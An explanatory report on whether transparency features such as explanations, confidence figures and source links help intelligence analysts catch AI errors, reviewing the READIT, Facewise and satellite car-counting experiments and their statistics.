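# Why transparency about AI systems does not always improve people's verification of AI outputs in intelligence analysis

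## What analysts check and what transparency shows them

Intelligence analysts judge what is happening in the world, or what is likely to happen, for people who have to decide what to do. Their information is incomplete and sometimes deliberately false. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes the job in *AI and expertise* as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and military planners cannot walk round an enemy's missile site, so they have an intelligence service observe and interpret these things for them.

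Analysts now give part of that work to AI systems, which search, translate, summarise and identify objects in images. Analysts are supposed to check the outputs. To help them, officials and researchers often propose transparency, meaning any information that users get about how an AI system works, how well it performs, or what a particular output is based on. But in several experiments, transparency changed how people felt about a system, or how far they followed it, without making them better at finding its mistakes.

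### AI in the agencies in 2026

Much of the AI at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works on satellite and aerial imagery, is computer vision. Bredenkamp (2026), the agency's director, told a House subcommittee in April that analysts use it, including tools from the Maven programme, to detect objects automatically and sort what needs attention. The agency expects to take in more than three times as much data by fiscal year 2032.

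The CIA plans to use AI for written analysis too. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said in April that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments (the headline conclusions of an intelligence report), edit text and compare drafts with the profession's standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that such coworkers would be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported in September that the National Security Agency hopes AI will greatly shorten searches that now take days or weeks.

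Mistakes in intelligence analysis can kill people. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir's Maven software had recommended the site as a target. The cause is still disputed. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The strike illustrates the stakes but is not evidence either way about the effects of transparency.

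### Fifty reports and one judgement

In an invented case, an analyst has received fifty reports about a foreign naval base over ten days: accounts from agents, intercepted messages, notes on satellite images and some local press. A minister wants to know by this afternoon whether the ships there are preparing for their annual exercise or for a blockade of a neighbouring country. The analyst runs the reports through an AI tool and gets back a one-page summary. Its main judgement is that an exercise is likely, and it cites five of the fifty reports.

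The obvious first step is for the analyst to open those five and compare their wording with the AI summary's. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a senior analyst in the US government, gives an example of what can go wrong. A surveillance team notes that a driver went through stop lights, drove the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over. If the AI summary contains only the word "evasively", it has replaced the facts with a conclusion. In the naval case, the summary might have "routine loading" where the agent wrote "loading".

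Analysts also check the quality of the reports themselves. ICD 203, the US directive on analytic work, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists what they should consider: how complete and how old the information is, what access and motive the source had, and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. It also matters whether reports share a source, since five reports that all go back to one harbour official should count as one.

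Looking for what is missing takes longer. Forty-five of the fifty reports do not appear in the summary, and one of them may mention that the crews' leave has been cancelled or that a hospital ship has docked. Nothing in the summary indicates such an omission. The analyst has to search or read the other reports, which uses up some of the time the tool saved, and the time checking takes has a large effect on whether people check at all. The fifty reports may also have a gap. Perhaps nobody has collected anything from the neighbouring country's coast. ICD 203 also makes analysts responsible for identifying such gaps.

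Even if every sentence in the summary is faithful and no important report is missing, the conclusion can still be wrong, because a navy loads fuel, food and ammunition before both an exercise and a blockade. The analyst needs a fact that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. The announcement of an exercise does little to distinguish them, since a navy planning a blockade also has good reason to announce an exercise. ICD 203 calls for analysts to test alternative explanations in this way, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have large effects.

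### Why analysts seldom learn that they were wrong

Intelligence analysts often never find out whether their judgements were right, whereas a weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that can be confirmed with the right information, such as the number of ships at a pier. A mystery depends on human behaviour, and the analyst may never be able to know the answer. An admiral's intentions are a mystery, and may remain one even after the ships move. If a minister issues a warning and no blockade follows, either the warning worked or nobody had planned a blockade. Dstl makes the general point that people can rarely tell what would have happened if they had acted differently.

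Even a puzzle can take a long time to settle. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) analysed interviews with intelligence professionals about AI tools they had used. One of them recalled needing "a month or longer" to find the actual answer. By then other people had "latched on to the AI output" and had to tell their bosses that they had been wrong. Formal reviews come later still. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products after a review of reports from the past decade (CIA, 2026). The stated grounds were tradecraft standards and political independence, not AI, but the case illustrates how late a formal correction can come.

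An analyst in this position cannot learn from experience how often a summarising tool is wrong, or on what kinds of question. Older colleagues may not be much help. In two of the incidents that Dorton analysed, colleagues using the AI could no longer recognise its errors because they had come to depend on it and had stopped maintaining the knowledge they needed to do so. Transparency is attractive partly because it might replace this missing feedback.

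### Five kinds of transparency

A process description explains how a system works in general. In the naval case, it might be a note that the tool ranks the reports by their similarity to the question and summarises only the top twenty. The analyst would then know that thirty reports had played no part in the answer. NGA has two practices of this kind. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes a standard label informing readers that an AI-made product "has not been touched by human hands". MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says* reports a standard model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. The label is less informative than the card, because readers learn from it that nobody has checked the product but not where to look for errors.

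Explanations are stated reasons for a particular output, for example that the loading began on the same date as in the last three exercise years. The analyst can challenge these reasons. But a language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model produced the answer. McMahon wants intelligence agencies to adopt the criteria of the US standards institute NIST, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that generated the output.

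A confidence figure is a number, such as 0.79, shown next to the answer. Dorton and Harper remark in *Trustable AI* that no commander would accept ".79" from a human analyst who had been asked for reasons. The number is also ambiguous, because it could mean either the likelihood of an event or confidence in the basis for the judgement. ICD 203 requires analysts to keep these out of the same sentence and sets terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for 55 to 80%. The figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 79% of the outputs marked 0.79 turn out to be right.

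Source links take the analyst from a sentence in the summary back to the evidence behind it, which none of the other kinds of transparency does on its own. But they lead only to what the tool used, so they would not show the analyst the hospital ship in report 38. Access to all the underlying material is better for finding what the tool left out. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, quote a user of a system whose new version no longer displayed the raw data. The change "really pissed off a lot of people", because they had used faint signals in that data to notice things the computer had missed.

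The last kind is an accuracy record, which shows how often the tool was right on past cases with known answers. Analysts can use it to judge how wary to be on average, but not to find the bad summary in today's batch. A record that developers compiled on puzzles such as ship counts is also weak evidence of how well the same tool reads an admiral's intentions.

### Trust, reliance, checking and accuracy

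Writers on the subject often slide from one of these outcomes to another, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Dorton and Stanley use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Studies usually measure trust by questionnaire, for instance by asking people how strongly they agree that they can depend on the system. Dorton and Stanley add that people's behaviour often, but not always, matches this attitude. An analyst may distrust an AI-generated summary but still pass it on because a minister is waiting for it.

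Reliance is the behaviour: how far the person's answer follows the AI's. With yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often the two agree, or how often people drop their own first answer for the AI's. With numbers they can measure the distance moved:

weight given to the AI = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an analyst first puts the chance of a blockade at 20%, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's figure is the 10-point shift divided by the 40-point gap, or 0.25. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

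Verification is what a person does to find out whether an AI output is correct. Software logs can record which sources someone opened, for how long, and whether they searched beyond the cited ones. These records measure effort, but a person can open every report and still miss the word that matters, so it also helps to know whether people who opened the relevant source noticed the error.

Accuracy is how often, or how nearly, the final answer is correct, and measuring it requires ground truth, a known correct answer. A common measure for percentage forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Because they need ground truth, experimenters tend to use puzzles, which have a known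 answer, while much of the work that worries ministers consists of mysteries, which do not. Dstl tried structured experiments on intelligence work and found them less helpful than it had hoped, partly because few military staff are free to take part, which can leave too little data for a statistically significant result.

Hypothetical figures show how these measures can diverge. An analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 70 of them, first without explanations and then with them. Because each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the correct one.

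| | AI right (70 cases) | AI wrong (30 cases) | Answers that follow the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | accepts 50, rejects 20 | accepts 10, rejects 20 | 60 | 70 |
| With explanations | accepts 60, rejects 10 | accepts 20, rejects 10 | 80 | 70 |

The number of outputs the analyst accepts rises from 60 to 80, but accuracy does not change because the explanations led the analyst to accept ten more right outputs and ten more wrong ones. Underreliance (rejecting right outputs) has halved, and overreliance (accepting wrong ones) has doubled. This would quite possibly look like a success on a trust questionnaire.

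The result also depends on how good the AI is. In the table, explanations raise the acceptance of right outputs by about 14 percentage points (from 50 to 60 out of 70) and of wrong outputs by about 33 (from 10 to 20 out of 30). If q is the share of outputs that are right, the change in accuracy is

q × 14.3 − (1 − q) × 33.3 percentage points

When q is 0.7, this is zero. The same shift in behaviour raises accuracy by about 9.5 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, and lowers it by the same amount if the AI is right half the time. So when explanations "improved accuracy" in an experiment, the reason may only be that people followed a good AI more closely. Checking whether they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones requires looking at the two columns separately.

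### The case for transparency

Supporters of transparency start from the profession's own rules. McMahon traces these to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law in 2004 making someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. The standards date from 2007 and were revised in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards, and analysts must be trained in them every year. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, assess alternatives, and make the most accurate judgement the information allows. Researchers have since used the same standards to build a scorecard for AI systems.

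McMahon applies two of these standards to analysts who use generative AI tools. One standard requires analysts to separate evidence from assumption and judgement. If a tool has written the draft, they can do this only if the tool has made the same separation, so it must cite its source documents, mark exact quotations, and state the assumptions on which its conclusions depend. For the standard on alternatives, the tool must offer other plausible explanations and explain why each is weaker. McMahon concludes that analysts using a tool that cannot do these things are unlikely to meet the standards.

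This argument that transparency is necessary seems largely right, since nobody can trace an unsourced sentence to its source. But an analyst who has the link may not click on it. McMahon acknowledges this difficulty, citing studies in which office workers let an AI's judgement replace their own. One of McMahon's remedies is a new passage in ICD 203 requiring analysts to rely on their own independent judgement when they use generative AI. A page with citations, stated assumptions and a paragraph on alternatives might also get less scrutiny than a bare answer, because it looks like the work of a careful colleague.

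Dstl's argument is more practical. Analysts compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and in doing so they learn about the system as well as the world. Dstl argues that they can decide faster whether an answer is useful if they can see how the system reached it. Otherwise they trust the system less, their work slows down, and expensive systems end up unused. This is a good reason to want transparency, but it concerns speed and adoption, and analysts can adopt a tool and work quickly with it while still missing its errors.

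The main evidence from analysts themselves comes from Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*. They used the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks a person to recall one real event and then goes through what happened and why. Participants described 30 incidents in which they gained or lost trust in an AI system at work (one each, except for one person who described two). The researchers noted which factors from a list appeared in each incident. The most prominent were performance and explainability, the extent to which a user can understand what the system is doing and why. Most incidents involved at least two factors. Explainability came up in eight of the nine naval incidents that Dorton and Harper had reported earlier, including all five in which somebody lost trust.

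Those numbers reflect what experienced people remember as having mattered to them. This has some value because they had used the tools in real operations, which most participants in experiments have not. But the sample is small, the tools predate today's language models, and the outcome measured is trust. Nobody scored the analysts' answers or compared the same analyst with and without an explanation.

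One naval collector of signals intelligence understood the system's algorithm well enough to know that it was good at flagging signals a human might miss but poor at classifying them, and used it only for flagging. Knowing how the system worked led the collector to rely on it selectively, as supporters of transparency hope people will.

In another story, a junior watchstander on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat. The watchstander did not know that the software was set to automatically label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. One line describing this process might have prevented the false alarm. But the officer who caught the error did not need that line, because the ship's operating area, the range, and other intelligence on where the threat actually was showed that the report could not be true.

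## A reporting tool built to intelligence analysis standards

In an experiment, researchers at Arizona State University built two versions of an AI reporting tool called READIT, one much more transparent than the other. They gave the two versions to 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and scored the analysts' reports. Analysts who used the more transparent version had a higher opinion of the tool, but their reports were not detectably better and scored slightly lower on average.

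### Nine standards turned into ratings

The researchers designed READIT around the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which a US public-private exchange programme produced in 2019. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) explains that intelligence agencies already grade their analysts' reports against the nine standards in ICD 203, so they could grade an AI system in much the same way. A rater scores the system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard.

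For example, a summarising tool could earn a "good" for separating evidence from conclusions if it stated how many reports a summary came from and linked to them. Its developers would also have to supply documents on the training data, the type of model and the assumptions behind both. The tool would score poorly on presenting alternatives if it offered only one summary when the data were thin or noisy.

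A reviewer who applies ICD 203 to a report has one set of claims and sources to compare, whereas a MAST rating covers whatever the system might produce. A tool with top marks for sourcing can therefore still misquote an agent in a particular output. Even the accuracy standard, as Blasch and colleagues describe it, is largely about stating likelihood and timing clearly, which a rater can assess without knowing whether the statement is true.

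MAST's designers also wanted to increase analysts' trust in AI systems. In their example, an analyst has to sort through large amounts of material with an AI system, and they ask what its developers could do "to increase your trust in system outputs". More trust is an improvement only if the outputs deserve it. Blasch and colleagues illustrated MAST with three hypothetical cases, so it was still untested whether a high-scoring system would help anyone do better work.

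### How the team designed READIT

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the design method, whose name is short for a "principles-based approach" to designing trustworthy AI with MAST. Designers first choose a task and set target MAST ratings. They then invent features to reach those targets, combine the features into mock-ups, and have outsiders rate them. If the ratings are good enough, the designers build a working prototype, and people do a realistic task with it before rating it again. The method requires designers to collect MAST ratings from the outsiders, but measuring whether the prototype improves people's decisions is only "highly encouraged".

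The first READIT was a tool for monitoring social media. The team showed mock-ups to 43 people recruited online, 17 of whom saw the more transparent version and 26 the less transparent one. Those who saw the more transparent version rated it higher on eight of the nine standards and trusted it more. They had only watched a narrated walk-through and had not used the tool, so a description of the features was enough to raise trust.

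Pilot participants and the project's advisers doubted that real analysts would find this version credible, and the team had no suitable data for it. The team switched to a ready-made puzzle from a 2011 visual analytics competition, in which the player searches thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. The competition supplied a known answer, so the team could score the analysts' reports.

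The new READIT grouped the news reports by topic and summarised them. In the fuller version, analysts could also open the original articles and read about how the tool worked. The basic version had only what the task required. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) lists the differences under each standard and gives the analysts' ratings, here on a scale from 1 to 4. The p-value is the probability of a gap in ratings at least as large as the one observed if the choice of version made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is 0.05 or less.

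| Standard | Fuller READIT | Basic READIT | Mean rating, fuller and basic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Full articles, source descriptions, notes on training data and possible biases | Summaries only | 3.27, 2.50 | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty | Numerical scores for how well keywords fit a topic and how alike two topics are | Shades of blue for likeness, without numbers | 2.91, 2.42 | 0.129 |
| Separating evidence from results | Original text as well as the summary | Summary without the original | 3.27, 2.25 | 0.004 |
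| Alternatives | Option to reorder a chart so that related topics sit together | Fixed order | 2.91, 1.25 | 0.001 |
| Customer relevance | Filters by topic and place | No filters | 3.18, 3.17 | 0.961 |
| Logic | Notes on how the tool prepares the data | No notes | 3.18, 2.25 | 0.024 |
| Change | Similar searches by other agencies | None | 2.82, 1.75 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy | Validation results, and full text for testing the summaries | Neither | 3.18, 1.92 | below 0.001 |
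| Visualisation | Three interactive charts | Two static charts | 3.09, 2.42 | 0.095 |

The biggest gap is on alternatives, but the feature does not seem to justify it. READIT's fuller version let analysts rearrange a chart, which may be handy but does not give them a rival explanation to test, as an alternative under ICD 203 would.

The gap may be partly due to how the researchers collected the ratings. Each question came with a description of the relevant feature, so analysts with the basic version read that READIT "is not able to show alternative results" just before they rated it on alternatives. For the accuracy question, they read that the missing source material made the summaries difficult to assess. Salehi and colleagues used MAST both to design the tools and to evaluate them, and they anticipate the objection that this is circular. They reply that the people giving the ratings had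 no part in the design. That is a fair answer to a charge of bias, but the ratings may still partly reflect the descriptions the analysts had just read.

### A plot in Vastopolis

Salehi and colleagues recruited 25 DHS analysts, of whom 23 finished, 11 using the fuller version and 12 using the basic one. More than half had at least six years' experience. The analysts took part by video call and knew that their task was fictional. The researchers asked them to imagine monitoring the news for a large US city called Vastopolis, where terrorist activity had gone unnoticed for five months. To make the task feel more serious, the researchers added that the previous person on the assignment had failed and been demoted.

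After watching a training video and taking a short quiz, the analysts had about an hour to find the threat and write a 250-word report naming the type of activity and the group behind it. Some of the articles were red herrings that together formed plausible but wrong stories. Two researchers scored each report from 1 to 5. A report made up mainly of red herrings got 1 or 2, and one containing only elements of the true plot got 5. The scorers agreed about 74% of the time, and when they disagreed, the lower score counted.

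Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) describe the scoring differently in an earlier version of the same paper, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, where they say they averaged four researchers' scores. Both versions report identical results. The published means are consistent with whole-number scores, so the later description is probably correct.

The team tested a second tool, Facewise, with 146 airport security officers. Facewise compares the photo on a traveller's identity document with one supposedly taken at the airport and predicts whether they show the same person. The table gives the main results for both tools.

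| Measure | READIT: fuller, basic | p | Facewise: fuller, basic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 27.8, 19.9 | 0.002 | 26.5, 21.0 | below 0.001 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11, 4.42 | 0.119 | 4.62, 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Trust by type of information (1 to 7) | 4.57, 3.73 | 0.135 | 4.26, 4.00 | 0.188 |
| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 2.55, 3.33 | 0.05 | 2.67, 3.10 | 0.021 |
| Perceived benefit (1 to 5) | 3.45, 3.00 | 0.303 | 3.37, 3.01 | 0.031 |
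| Credibility (1 to 7) | 5.39, 4.44 | 0.033 | 4.31, 4.23 | 0.712 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 274, 214 | 0.137 | 13.3, 11.3 | 0.010 |
| Performance | 2.82, 3.33 out of 5 | 0.505 | 77%, 75% correct | 0.097 |

Analysts with the fuller READIT found it less risky to use and more credible, but their reports scored about half a point lower. They also seem to have worked more slowly. Cohen and colleagues report that these analysts took ten minutes longer on average to complete the task, which is a lot for an exercise meant to last an hour, though the difference is not significant.

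### What groups of 11 and 12 can show

It would be wrong to conclude that transparency made the reports worse. The scores varied so much within each group that a half-point gap could easily be chance. With a pooled standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.80 points, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(2.82 − 3.33) ± 2.08 × 1.80 × √(1/11 + 1/12) ≈ −0.51 ± 1.57

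or from about −2.1 to +1.1 points. So the data are compatible with the fuller version lowering scores by two points, which would be a disaster on a five-point scale, and with it raising them by one, which would be well worth having.

The scores varied so widely because analysts tended either to solve the case or to miss it. If the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, only one set of eleven fits the mean and standard deviation that Salehi and colleagues report for the fuller version: four 5s, one 4, one 2 and five 1s. If just two of the analysts who scored 1 had found the true plot and scored 5, the fuller version would have had the higher average score.

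An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of about 2.2 points four times out of five, and smaller differences less often. Detecting a half-point difference as reliably would have required roughly 200 analysts in each group. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they fell short of their intended sample because serving analysts are hard to recruit.

The result still suggests that a gain of more than about one point is unlikely, so the extra information probably does not turn mostly wrong reports into mostly right ones. This is surprising because only the fuller version gave analysts the original articles, which alone might have produced a large advantage.

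A second limitation, more important for verification, is that the experiment did not measure whether analysts would have noticed a bad summary. READIT grouped and summarised articles rather than giving analysts an answer to accept or reject, and the researchers improved some of its output by hand. The red herrings were in the articles themselves, so an analyst could follow one to the wrong conclusion even if the AI made no mistake. The report score therefore measures how well analysts sorted true leads from false ones.

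### Two accounts of the trust results

The small sample affects the trust results too. Salehi and colleagues compared trust in READIT five times, using a general questionnaire, a questionnaire about the kinds of information that affect trust, and each of the second questionnaire's three parts. Trust was higher with the fuller version in all five comparisons, but only one difference was significant. That was for "purpose", roughly whether people believe that the system can help them with their task, where the mean was 4.09 for the fuller version and 2.77 for the other (p = 0.013). This result would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.01 set by a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for making several comparisons.

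Cohen and colleagues describe the results from the same 23 analysts more confidently. In their results section, they correctly state that trust was significantly higher in the purpose dimension. In their discussion, they report "statistically significant differences" in MAST ratings and in answers to the second trust questionnaire, and take these as support for their design method. They do not mention there that the questionnaire's overall score and its other two parts showed no significant difference. Their summary of the experiment also omits the report scores, although they later mention that higher trust does not necessarily mean better performance.

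The fuller READIT may well have raised trust. Its 0.69-point lead in general trust was larger than the significant 0.44-point lead in Facewise, and a study with more analysts might have shown whether the effect was real. But if 23 analysts are too few to rule out an effect on trust, they are also too few to rule out an effect on report scores, in either direction.

The firmer finding is that people who rated a tool highly on MAST also tended to trust it. In READIT, differences in total MAST scores accounted for 58% of the variation in general trust and 70% in credibility. Salehi and colleagues also combined trust, benefit, credibility and reverse-scored risk into roughly a single average, which correlated closely with MAST scores. They take this as evidence that MAST captures a broad range of people's opinions about a system. A less favorable interpretation is that people who liked the tool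 rated it well on every questionnaire, since they completed them all in one sitting.

### Nobody reported which features the analysts used

The extra features could improve a report only if analysts used them. Salehi and colleagues mention in the 2023 version of the paper that the software logged button clicks and other activity during the task, so it should have been possible to count how many analysts opened the articles or the page about how READIT worked. Neither version gives these counts, and the 2024 version leaves the behavioural data for future work.

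Cohen and colleagues rank READIT's features, and the "About" page, which has notes on the model and its training data, comes out as particularly important for trust. This ranking doesn't show whether analysts used the page. They calculated it from the analysts' MAST ratings, using the design team's own judgement of which features served which standards, so the page could have scored well without anyone opening it.

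The topic bubbles in the fuller version may even have done harm. A bigger bubble meant that a topic came up more often in the news, but in pilot tests, people who were not analysts took the big bubbles to be the important ones. That is a serious mistake when looking for a plot that nobody has noticed, because the common topics are likely to be the ordinary ones. Salehi and colleagues explained the bubbles in the training video but admit that they never tested whether the analysts understood or used them.

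Several explanations remain for the lack of a clear benefit. The analysts may have ignored the extra information, or used it and learned nothing that changed their minds. Some may have misread it, or spent time on it that they needed to read the news. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If analysts never opened the articles, a designer could put the relevant passages beside the summary, but this would not help analysts who had read the articles and still believed the red herrings.

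### Facewise and the airport officers

Facewise comes closer to testing how people check an AI's output, because the AI gave an answer that could be wrong. Each officer judged 80 pairs of photos with known answers. At least half were hard pairs, drawn largely from a database of siblings. In both versions, the officers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

The basic version then showed only the AI's verdict, same or different, and the document's expiry date. The fuller version added a confidence figure from 0 to 100%, a warning when confidence was low, and alerts for expired or altered documents. Officers could also click to see the facial features that had most influenced the verdict, the sources of the training images, how the system calculated the confidence figure, and how often they and the system had agreed.

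The officers rated the fuller version higher on all nine standards, including accuracy (2.82 against 2.42, p = 0.005), although both versions used the same face-matching algorithm. Officers using the fuller version took about 18% longer to answer, and their own accuracy was 77%, against 75% with the basic version. The approximate 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.5 percentage points worse to 4.5 points better, so a small benefit is quite possible and a large one is unlikely. With 73 officers in each group, this comparison is much more informative than the READIT result.

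The AI got only about 56% of the hard pairs right, little better than guessing between two answers. On the easy pairs, it was right more than 95% of the time, according to the 2023 version of the paper. By a rough calculation, the AI alone would have scored between 75% and 80% overall, about the same as the officers using it.

That similarity could mean that the officers went along with the AI most of the time, mistakes included, or that they corrected many of its mistakes and overruled it about as often when it was right. Separate results for right and wrong AI answers would show which happened, but Salehi and colleagues do not report them. They do note that Facewise would allow an analysis of whether trust matched the system's performance.

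The performance information in the fuller version may not have helped much either. Officers could look up how well the system had done on its training data, and the algorithm had reached 95% accuracy on test data during training. If that was the figure they saw, it was badly misleading about the siblings because it described accuracy on the earlier photos.

### Work on MAST since the experiment

Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST is useful for designing systems that people will trust, but that high ratings may not lead to better performance by the person and the AI together. They leave open whether MAST is related to *appropriate* trust. Besides the confusing bubbles, they suggest that weak AI and too little variety among the photos may have hidden a performance benefit. These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

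Some later work has pursued the question with Facewise. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis, which found that details of how people interact with the AI help explain when MAST-inspired features improve decisions. CAOE, a university centre, is funding a newer project at Arizona State and describes it in *CHIMERAS*. The project uses Facewise and a baggage-screening tool to vary both the explanations and the order in which the person and the AI decide. The team is also improving the AI, because some earlier models performed worse than the airport officers. CAOE gives no results yet.

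*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard with the explicit goal of matching users' trust to a system's performance. The scorecard comes from two US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos. Transparency is one of its five dimensions, alongside how well developers have measured the system's performance, its bias and robustness, its safety and security, and its usability. Users are meant to see these scores together with performance figures, so that they can trust the system as much as is warranted.

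READIT now looks dated because its summaries came from language models released around 2019 and 2020, which are far weaker than the ones agencies are adopting today. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. A modern tool could write the whole 250-word report and cite an article for every sentence, so the analyst's job would be much closer to checking the draft. Researchers repeating the experiment could plant errors in the draft, record which citations each analyst opened, and count how many errors each analyst caught.

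## Counting cars in satellite images with a more detailed AI readout

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) tested whether imagery analysts would accept or reject an AI's count of the cars in a satellite image, a kind of decision the analysts who tested READIT never had to make. Some analysts saw a single number. Others saw a table of six statistical models and had to work out from it which number was the AI's best estimate. The analysts with the table made fewer errors, but the table may have helped mainly because it gave them no single answer to copy, not because it made the AI more transparent.

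Hood, who works at the imagery agency NGA, did the research during a fellowship at the US National Intelligence University in 2020–21. The AI in the experiments was fictional, so the results depend less on the technology of the time than the READIT results do.

### One number or six models

Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They had about eight years' experience on average. The analysts counted the four-door sedans in four blurry images, which also contained hatchbacks and two-door cars that looked much the same from above. Two other analysts had counted the sedans beforehand to establish the right answers. They agreed about 92% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

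Hood told the participants that an AI agent using the "latest algorithms" would count the cars too, but in fact made up its output. In the simple format, they saw only the AI's count, for example 4. In the detailed format, they saw a large table. These are the most important rows of the sample that Hood printed:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
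| −2 log likelihood | 3853 | 3824 | 4351 | 3421 | 3555 | 3422 |
| AIC | 3543 | 3122 | 3129 | 3475 | 3659 | 3239 |
| AICC | 3846 | 3827 | 3449 | 3495 | 3963 | 3227 |
| BIC | 3727 | 3112 | 3447 | 3118 | 3927 | 3857 |
| Estimated number of sedans | 7 | 4 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 24 |

Hood gave these analysts a short lesson in reading the table, which came down to finding the model with the lowest AIC and BIC. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria score how well a statistical model fits its data, with a penalty for complexity:

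AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the model. Lower scores are better. Model 2 has the lowest AIC (3122) and BIC (3112), so the AI's answer is 4, the same as in the simple format.

The sample table would have baffled an analyst who knew some statistics. AICC is a version of AIC for small samples, and its row is also labeled "smaller is better", but its lowest value belongs to Model 6, which found 24 sedans. The AIC is the figure in the top row plus a penalty, so it cannot be lower than that figure, yet the table shows it as lower for four of the six models. Analysts could therefore use the table by following Hood's rule without being able to make sense of it.

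The table also didn't help them check the count against the image. Its other rows gave each model's coefficients for things like length, shadow and angle, but it didn't show which objects the AI had counted as sedans. If the AI had drawn a box around each car it counted, an analyst could have spotted a hatchback among them. The US spy satellite agency is expanding its research on letting analysts trace how algorithms reach their conclusions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* (2026).

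### Why the AI's numbers were random

Hood drew the AI's counts at random from a range centred on the true count. If an image contained 20 sedans, one analyst might see an AI count of 14 and another 26. The AI's counts were right on average, so they did not push the group's answers up or down overall, but the count any one analyst saw was usually wrong.

This let Hood score each answer in two ways. Error was the answer's distance from the true count, and reliance was its closeness to the AI's number. Suppose there are 20 sedans and the AI's number is 26. An analyst who copies the AI has an error of 6 and a distance from the AI of 0, while one who counts perfectly has an error of 0 and a distance of 6. If the AI had always been right, both analysts would have answered 20 and Hood could not have told them apart.

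Hood doesn't report how wide the range was, which matters for judging the AI's advice. If the range was narrow, an analyst could have improved their estimate by averaging it with the AI's number, but if it was wide, they would have done better to ignore the AI's number.

### Fewer errors with the detailed format

| Measure | Detailed format | Simple format | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (cars) | 3.94 | 6.06 | 0.025 |
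| Average distance from the AI's number (cars) | 5.01 | 6.01 | 0.26 |
| Self-reported reliance (1 to 7) | 3.35 | 3.72 | 0.06 |
| Analysts who finished | 22 of 38 | 25 of 37 | 0.39 |

The detailed format reduced the average error by about a third, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.3 to 4 cars. The test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.7, a substantial effect that would put the typical analyst with the table ahead of about three-quarters of those with the single number. Hood reports a d of 3.35, which would mean that the two groups barely overlapped, but that calculation divides the difference by the standard error, which measures uncertainty about an average, instead of the standard deviation, which measures the spread among analysts.

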